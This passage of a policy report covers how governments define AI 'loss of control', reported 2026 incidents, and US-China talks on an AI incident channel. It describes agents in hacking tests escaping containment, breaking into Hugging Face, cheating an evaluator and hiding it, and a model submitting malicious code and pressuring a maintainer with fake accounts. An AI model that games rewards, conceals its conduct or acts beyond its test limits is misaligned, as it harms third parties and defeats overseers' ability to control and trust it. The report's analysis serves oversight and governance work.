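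The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The EU Code also includes loss of control on its short list of risks. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by the United Nations University, names AI deception as one possible cause of loss of control.

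These authors did not all mean the same thing.

| Text | What "loss of control" covers |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 | An unauthorised party, such as an enemy hacker, takes over a weapon |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
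| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Weapons knowledge spreads beyond control; separately, an AI system acts beyond human control |
| UN Panel's brief, 2026 | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |

The definitions differ in how severe a loss of control must be. The International AI Safety Report counts control as lost only when people can see no way to regain it. The EU and UN Panel definitions set a lower threshold, unreliable control, which includes control that works most of the time. One government could therefore tell its public that loss of control has never happened while another said it happened in 2026, and both would be applying their definitions correctly.

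Translation adds to the confusion. Chinese officials want AI to be *kekong*, or "controllable", a word that Chinese technology policy also uses for equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The Cyberspace Administration's rules for chatbots also require companies to keep answers within political limits. So a Chinese delegate who agrees that AI must stay under control may mean human control over AI systems or state control over the companies that provide them.

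Military officials use the phrase in yet another sense. The pledge by American and Chinese leaders to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons concerns who authorises a launch. It does not apply to a commercial model that gets out of its test environment, the kind of event officials had to deal with in 2026.

### The breach at Hugging Face

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced public model, and a stronger unreleased model. The researchers had lowered the models' safeguards, as is common in such tests, to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

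The agents tried to get the answers instead of solving the problems. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the activity ran from May to July, and no human directed the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and reached one of OpenAI's research clusters.

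Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, announced it on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. It disclosed this on 21 July and later conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

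The damage was small. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) reports that nobody stole customer data, though software writes the OECD's incident entries and the OECD does not treat them as its official view. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

Defenders used a Chinese open-weight model alongside American ones to contain the breach, according to Küsters's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European policy centre. Sherman (2026) likewise observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company while a Chinese one offered a defence. American officials who want to limit Chinese open models would have to weigh this defensive use against the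 risks.

This was the first case of its kind that the public heard about, though many observers called it the first real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One dated from January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic found the other three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

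### What the UN Panel concluded

The Panel published its brief unedited on 21 September 2026 so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could read it. The brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to need three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the OpenAI tests, the agents pursued a high score in ways their developers did not want, they were skilled enough to break into a well-known company, and the environment had weak barriers and nobody watching closely enough. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three conditions had now come together in a working system outside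 the laboratory.

The Panel uses reward hacking to explain how an agent could develop a misaligned goal. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, but they can only reward what they can measure. If a program rewards an agent for each correct answer, the agent earns the same reward for finding the answer key as for working out the answer, so training reinforces both behaviors. In reward tampering, a more extreme version, the agent interferes with the program that checks its answers. Greater capability does not solve either problem, because a more capable agent is also better at finding loopholes and hiding that it used them.

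The Panel considers it established that agents in real use can violate safety instructions and conceal their actions, and that OpenAI's staff had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also sees the conduct as part of a pattern. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the Panel had already warned in its July report, about two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions.

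The paper gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also leaves open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. It does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because having stopped these agents is weak evidence that people could stop better ones.

The press release states the conclusion more strongly, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach is not enough to support that claim, and this one was a poor test of traditional safeguards because OpenAI's were partly switched off. There is good evidence for the narrower finding that nobody has shown safeguards will work against agents that plan around them.

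### What the British institute and the Commission looked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which investigates such incidents, also had one itself. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff had been giving several models an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

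Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other cases. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and no harm resulted.

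The institute first handled this as a security incident. It improved isolation, monitoring and test security, and stopped leaving internet access on by default. On 23 October it published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026), on why the model did it. Staff still insist that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But they also argue that people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks with no test environment to prevent harm.

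Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the research behind the second account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, watched what the models did and questioned them about its limits. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 stood out.

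If a model's records show it reasoning that nothing is real, a developer can dismiss whatever it did next as play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July incident supports this advice, because the model reasoned the same way about people who did exist.

The institute has since looked for the same conduct before a model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Language models played every part in the scenario, so no real person was at risk. The model's filters against hacking were off, so the results describe what it attempts rather than what a customer would see.

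The European Commission treated the incidents as a regulatory matter. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

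Its case may depend on an exemption in the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' tests. However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the drafters probably never considered whether an agent that reaches the real world by accident counts as such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already on the market. Both companies signed the EU Code, which asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

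A regulator needs to know what the company did and when, but doesn't have to decide whether an agent has goals. American legislators have focused first on the AI systems themselves. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democratic and a Republican member of the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York policy institute, recommends that Congress examine the systemic failures with a view to regulation. A kill switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI probably could have halted the agents at any point if it had known what they were doing.

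### The case for plain carelessness

Several critics think the phrase "loss of control" flatters AI companies. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) notes that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, described the same events as proof of how capable its models had become. Klonick fears that legislators who accept this story will regulate an imaginary machine instead of requiring incident reports, independent audits of test environments and compensation for victims.

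Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make the same complaint about the Panel. They think the system did not fail, because its developers gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced few norms, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They also object that the Panel's brief describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group, even though it states that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand and imply no human-like mind. They argue that a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training, and that readers should not infer motives from it. They would rather rely on ordinary corporate liability, which does not depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe.

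The Panel's own "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It considers this explanation incomplete, however, because current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, and making tests more secure doesn't change those agents.

The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Tucker and colleagues describe a system that takes harmful shortcuts because of how its developers set its goal. This is reward hacking, which the Panel calls misalignment. Much of the disagreement is about who should answer for the result, and the Panel's label does make the company's part easier to overlook. The Panel also notes, with some justification, that applying liability law to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care.

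The British evidence counts against the sceptics on one point. If carelessness were the whole explanation, models would behave well wherever people told them clearly what was real, but Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations where it could state that real people would suffer. A company can keep a test off the internet, but an agent that books travel or repairs live software for a customer needs access to do the work. Küsters argues that the risk lies in the autonomy people grant, not in the model itself. Limiting that autonomy is a sensible remedy for some uses, but companies sell agents precisely because they are autonomous.

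Like the critics, Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's stated reasons were unreliable, and they concluded that evaluators should judge its conduct rather than try to infer its motives.

Others object to playing the events down. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that people in the field had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made a similar complaint and disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Commercial interests run through the debate, so the British institute's findings carry extra weight because it sells no models and its report embarrassed the institute itself.

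### Scientists from both sides of the Pacific

Scientists from rival countries agreed on the danger of losing control over AI systems well before their governments had an incident to discuss. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023 and have brought together Western researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University.

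At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification so that countries could check each other's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that every side could verify.

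The agents at OpenAI came close to crossing two of these red lines. They carried out a cyberattack on their own, though it did not cause the serious losses the scientists had in mind, and they hid their cheating from an evaluator. Unlike most official texts, the red lines were clear enough to recognise a near miss.

The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities instead of limits. Its first edition came out of an April 2025 conference with participants from American and Chinese universities and leading AI companies. Its main argument for cooperation was that rivals can share some safety work without giving away an advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, has a chapter on control and a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. They include least privilege, which gives an agent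 only the access its task requires, and interruptibility, which lets people stop it partway. A company could check its own systems against these engineering principles.

Bengio also took part in the Dialogues, so the Dialogues are not independent of the UN Panel's brief. The Chinese participants are mostly academics who cannot make commitments for the Chinese government. However, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, relayed the Panel's brief without objection, including its suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

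### How far the agreement goes

Britain, the EU, China and the UN Panel have all named AI systems that people cannot direct as a danger. The United States did so at Bletchley and Seoul but has since moved away from that position. Under the executive order of June 2026, a model like those in the OpenAI test would attract official attention for its hacking skill, whether or not it followed instructions.

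The second step seems closer for loss of control than for biological weapons, because the EU's and the UN Panel's definitions nearly match. But the Panel's definition binds no government, and neither text sets a numerical threshold. Based on the British tests, a threshold could be the share of runs in a standard exercise in which a model acts outside its instructions. Governments would first have to agree on how to count runs in which the model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the exercise isn't real.

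On the third step, government institutes have begun to run joint tests of agents. Incident reporting would be the more obvious practice, but it hardly exists between governments. It would help because, according to the Panel's brief, no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute each decided for themselves what to publish and when. Under the EU Code, companies have a duty to report to Brussels. Washington and Beijing have discussed an incident channel, but they do not yet exchange such reports through it.

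A government would disclose less by reporting an incident than by opening its laboratories, though a full account of how agents escaped would also reveal a company's weak points. No government has accepted a duty on loss of control that another government can check, so there are no examples of the fourth step.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, yet they took five days to work out together what had happened. If the target had been a company in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have seen an unexplained attack by American software, with no agreed counterpart to ask about it.

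## United States-China statements on nuclear decisions and AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments promised to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which they had lacked in July. This promise is the most practical result of three years of on-and-off talks. Nearly everything the two governments have agreed on about AI fits into a few sentences, so the exact wording matters.

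### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing apparently wanted to use the talks to steady the wider relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans had come to discuss AI itself.

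The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector. China wanted the UN at the centre of global rule-making, while the United States preferred to speak of building "global consensus". The two sides published separate accounts and announced no joint project.

When they met in Lima that November, Biden and Xi made a firmer statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI must not order a nuclear strike by itself.

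The Lima sentence keeps a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how much that person relies on AI. If software that reads satellite and radar data reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the government keeps its commitment as long as the president decides, even though almost everything the president knows came from the software. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting among the military advantages that AI may provide, and the Lima sentence restricts none of them.

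Neither government can check whether the other is keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, because that control depends on procedures inside the most secret parts of the other's armed forces. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither leader had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

### Three summits in 2026

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, American officials showed little interest in restarting the talks and concentrated on chips and computing power. The two governments did not hold another round for 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

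Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump told Fox News that they had discussed guardrails. He thought these were "a little hard" to agree on while the two countries were competing, but said he wanted some.

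Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks that followed in September, meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described the talks as the first official bilateral discussions devoted to AI alone since Trump's return. Lonergan writes that American officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue in which each government could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, which took place during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

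Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later both governments published their promise of a dialogue and an incident channel. The promise is largely consistent with Trump's remarks, because a channel for reporting accidents does not limit what either country may build.

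### The September texts

The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published its own English version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
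| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese officials have not adopted the term in their own texts. In Xinhua's account of the leaders' November meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence".

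The wording is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, and they seem to. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incidents" that way might conclude that the channel did not cover incidents involving ordinary commercial models.

The difference between "by" and "in" matters more. An exchange in October would have met the commitment in the American text, but the Chinese text required the exchange to take place in November, so Beijing had given a date that outsiders could hold it to.

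Neither text defines an incident. The dialogue was also a small part of the visit's long agenda. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach eight points of consensus") lists AI seventh, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

The same list includes a separate agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. An accident with an AI-guided drone could fall under either arrangement, and the governments have not said which would take precedence.

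### How an alert would travel

If an American laboratory found that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the computers of a port operator in Shanghai, several things would have to happen before anyone in China could act on a warning. The two governments have not publicly settled any of them.

Someone first has to decide that the break-in is serious enough to report. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Some weeks later, the question was still open on the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people close to the talks, including a source involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), lists three tasks, the first of which is to agree on categories and grades of risk. The two sides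 would have to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a severe loss of control.

The port case would probably count as an incident under any definition. A political video made with an American model is a harder case. Lonergan points out that Beijing sees AI security partly as the security of the Communist Party, and Yuyuan Tantian mentions that deepfakes could damage social trust. Chinese officials might want to report such a video as an incident, but American officials would consider it speech.

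EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Washington would then be responsible for sending the alert in the port example, but American officials would usually depend on the laboratory to tell them first.

The victim may also notice first, as Hugging Face did. The channel would then have to carry enquiries from the Chinese government as well as warnings. If a criminal gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model for an attack, the Chinese government and the model's developer might both be unaware of it. A rule that each country reports on its own models therefore works much better for closed models than for open ones.

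Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel. The American side could use the Treasury, whose secretary negotiated the arrangement, or one of the security agencies that deal with hacking. The Chinese side could use He Lifeng's trade officials, the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of State Security. A trade official can take a call at any hour, but the port needs someone who understands the technical evidence and can get its network disconnected.

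The fourth problem is the deadline for reporting, which Yuyuan Tantian includes among the points that the two governments must settle. The deadline would have to run from discovery, because OpenAI took weeks to learn what its agents had done. The five days that the EU Code allows companies would be too long for a foreign port whose systems were still under attack. A brief first notice within hours, followed by a fuller account, would suit both purposes.

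The contents of a notification are just as sensitive. To help the port, the Americans would have to describe how the agents got in, which addresses they were using and how to stop them. Those details would also expose the laboratory's weak points. Berkowitz found no indication of what a notification would contain, and the Chinese account also lists this as undecided.

Finally, the governments would have to follow up. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a government that fails to report an incident but does not say what they should be, and Bessent has not publicly proposed any. Without consequences, a government would be most tempted to stay quiet about the worst incidents, the ones that embarrassed its leading companies.

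The receiving government might not believe even a prompt, detailed alert. A government that had used an AI agent to spy on the port could call the intrusion an accident once somebody noticed. Chinese officials could check the American account against the port's own records, but these would show what the agents did, not what anyone intended. The first few alerts would therefore matter, because if their details proved accurate, the receiving government would have some reason to trust the next one.

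### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

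Both the American and Chinese agendas covered AI incidents. None of Yuyuan Tantian's three tasks directly matches Bessent's interest in testing methods, though the two governments would need a common way to measure risk if they wanted to grade it the same way. The reported parts of Bessent's speech did not mention the third Chinese task, giving more countries a voice in the discussion. The negotiating source told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November.

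Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI and would not allow it. These remarks contain no clear commitment.

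In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or a further round of talks, but it reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

The next day Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than the human "control" that Lima required, because a human could be involved just by approving a list of targets that nobody has time to read. Bessent did not say what makes an operation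 "major". His account is also the only source for the claim, since Xi's general statement about human control does not mention military operations.

On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the promised round of talks as scheduled for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session of officials. Bessent may have regarded the summit itself as the next exchange, which the American wording would allow. It is unclear whether officials met in the last week of November. Neither leader's side reported that the Shenzhen meeting produced a definition of an incident, a staffed channel or a test method.

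### Chips and the trade negotiators

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Washington had also put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on an export blacklist.

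Bessent considers the two policies compatible. He told CNBC that an agreement on human involvement in war had nothing to do with competition, and that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials have linked the subjects, raising chip controls at the first AI meeting in Geneva. From Beijing's perspective, Washington is asking China to share information about its models' failures while trying to stop Chinese companies from building better ones.

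The choice of negotiators makes chips even more likely to come up in the talks. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University expected the AI talks to lean towards trade and export controls because both countries' trade teams were now coordinating them. They saw a practical reason for this arrangement, since the trade teams already meet often and have a stable way to contact each other. Diplomats would have had to build a new channel from scratch.

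AI safety could be traded for concessions on other issues, because the same officials are negotiating tariff cuts, farm purchases, rare earths and a truce that expires in January 2027. Another leaders' meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed, either side could suspend the AI channel as an easy way to retaliate. So far the evidence suggests the channel can survive such disputes, since the November chip restrictions did not stop the summit and Xinhua's account of it was warm. Chip controls seem to limit what the two governments will share more than whether they will meet.

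### Lima and the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, calling for people to stay in control of these systems. Most members voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against, even though the Lima principle looks like one that every country could support.

The United States had therefore accepted a principle in a private meeting with its main rival, then publicly opposed a related text under a different president. This is probably partly a matter of scope. The Lima sentence concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while command, control and communications include the sensors, data links and software that inform that decision. Militaries want to use AI in those systems without discussing where they have put it.

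The forum also matters because a General Assembly resolution lets countries without nuclear weapons raise the subject every year and ask what the nuclear powers have done. A statement agreed by two leaders gives nobody else that right. The Trump administration has resisted even a UN scientific panel on civilian AI, so its objection to a UN text on nuclear command is unlikely to be about wording alone.

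The United States still objects to a UN role and China still wants one, as they did in Geneva. This helps explain why Yuyuan Tantian included other countries' participation among the tasks for the dialogue. A channel that only Washington and Beijing can use would do little to help the government of Kenya or Indonesia if an American or Chinese model attacked its hospitals.

### Whether the channel is worth having

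Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they have no means of enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand and reduce the chance that an accident leads to a conflict nobody wanted, so the lack of inspectors is not a defect. She draws on Cold War experience with the Soviet Union, although she thinks today's politics and the nature of AI both present new difficulties.

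The best argument for the channel is that an accident like the one at Hugging Face could happen across a border, and a false conclusion about who ordered it could be more dangerous than the damage itself. Even a message saying only "this is ours, and we are stopping it" would be useful in that case.

Yuyuan Tantian adds a longer-term benefit, a record of cases that shows how the risks are changing. The UN Panel saw the same benefit in shared incident reports. Diao Daming, of Renmin University in Beijing, makes a broader political case in state radio's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026) ("US-China consensus enriches bilateral relations"), describing the two countries as twin engines that could lead global AI governance. This assumes a willingness to cooperate that the Geneva talks did not show.

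Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but objects that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump's rejection of strong regulation leaves the American side little room for that discussion, although Bessent's proposal to compare pre-release testing methods is a modest start.

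The other objection is about the governments' capacity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support is not enough without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorise follow-up. Otherwise the result is "a channel rather than a process". The alert about the Shanghai port illustrates this, since agencies rather than presidents would have to answer nearly every unsettled question in it.

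California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that progress in Washington might be slow and that his state could try cooperation first. California could develop testing rules and let Chinese experts study them, but a state government could not easily receive and act on a warning from another country's security services.

Both governments also have reasons to distrust the channel. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models only weeks before the September summit, so some American officials will suspect that China would use incident reports to learn about the laboratories. Chinese officials could fear that Washington would use reports of failures by Chinese models to argue for bans. Both fears become more reasonable as the reports become more detailed. It would make sense to begin with short notices about attacks on third parties, which reveal less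 and are still useful.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders. This is needed because the first dialogue, held in Geneva, stopped when the US presidency changed hands, and the second exists largely because Trump and Xi get along.

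### On the four steps

The two governments have reached the first step on the scale, naming the same risk. Their leaders have said that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments accept that AI incidents are dangerous enough to need a communication channel. The agreement on conventional military operations may also count as a first step, but Beijing has not confirmed the American account of it.

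The United States and China have not reached the second step, a shared definition or threshold for AI incidents. This is more awkward for an incident channel than for a statement of principle, because an official on duty has to decide whether to call. The two countries could still open the channel first and refine the definition later, using the cases reported through it. They could start with a simple list of examples, such as an AI agent that enters a computer system in the other country without anyone ordering it to.

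The channel would be the third step, a shared practice. In September the two governments committed to having the channel, which is more than the Seoul ministers achieved on thresholds. A first test message, with a named person answering at each end, would be better evidence of a shared practice than another leaders' statement.

Neither government has taken the fourth step, accepting a duty that the other can check. The Lima statement comes closest to a duty but is almost impossible to verify. A duty to report AI incidents would be easier to check after the fact, at least when the victim is in the other country and has kept good records. If the governments want to move beyond promises, a duty to report those cases would be a more realistic start than one concerning nuclear command.

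## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and crisis hotlines

The United States and China have promised each other a communication channel for AI incidents but have not yet set one up. American and Soviet naval officers set up a channel for incidents at sea in 1972, and it remained in place after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Collisions and the offer of talks

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coast, began to follow American ships around the world. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone blinding searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close to carriers launching aircraft. The historian David Winkler lists these tactics in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). The Soviets complained in turn about American jets flying low over their ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US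 Navy, admitted that "it took two to play the game".

A Soviet destroyer hit the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967, and a second one hit it the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks. The next month, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over the carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on the bomber. The Soviet Union did not accept the offer of talks until November 1970.

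Winkler gives several likely reasons for the change of mind. The Soviet fleet had grown so quickly that men in their early thirties commanded its new missile ships, and in 1971 a Soviet captain told an American delegate that some of them lacked the maturity and skill for the job. The growing Soviet merchant fleet was exposed to American harassment. The Soviet navy also ranked low among the country's armed forces, and would gain prestige as the only service that dealt directly with its American counterpart.

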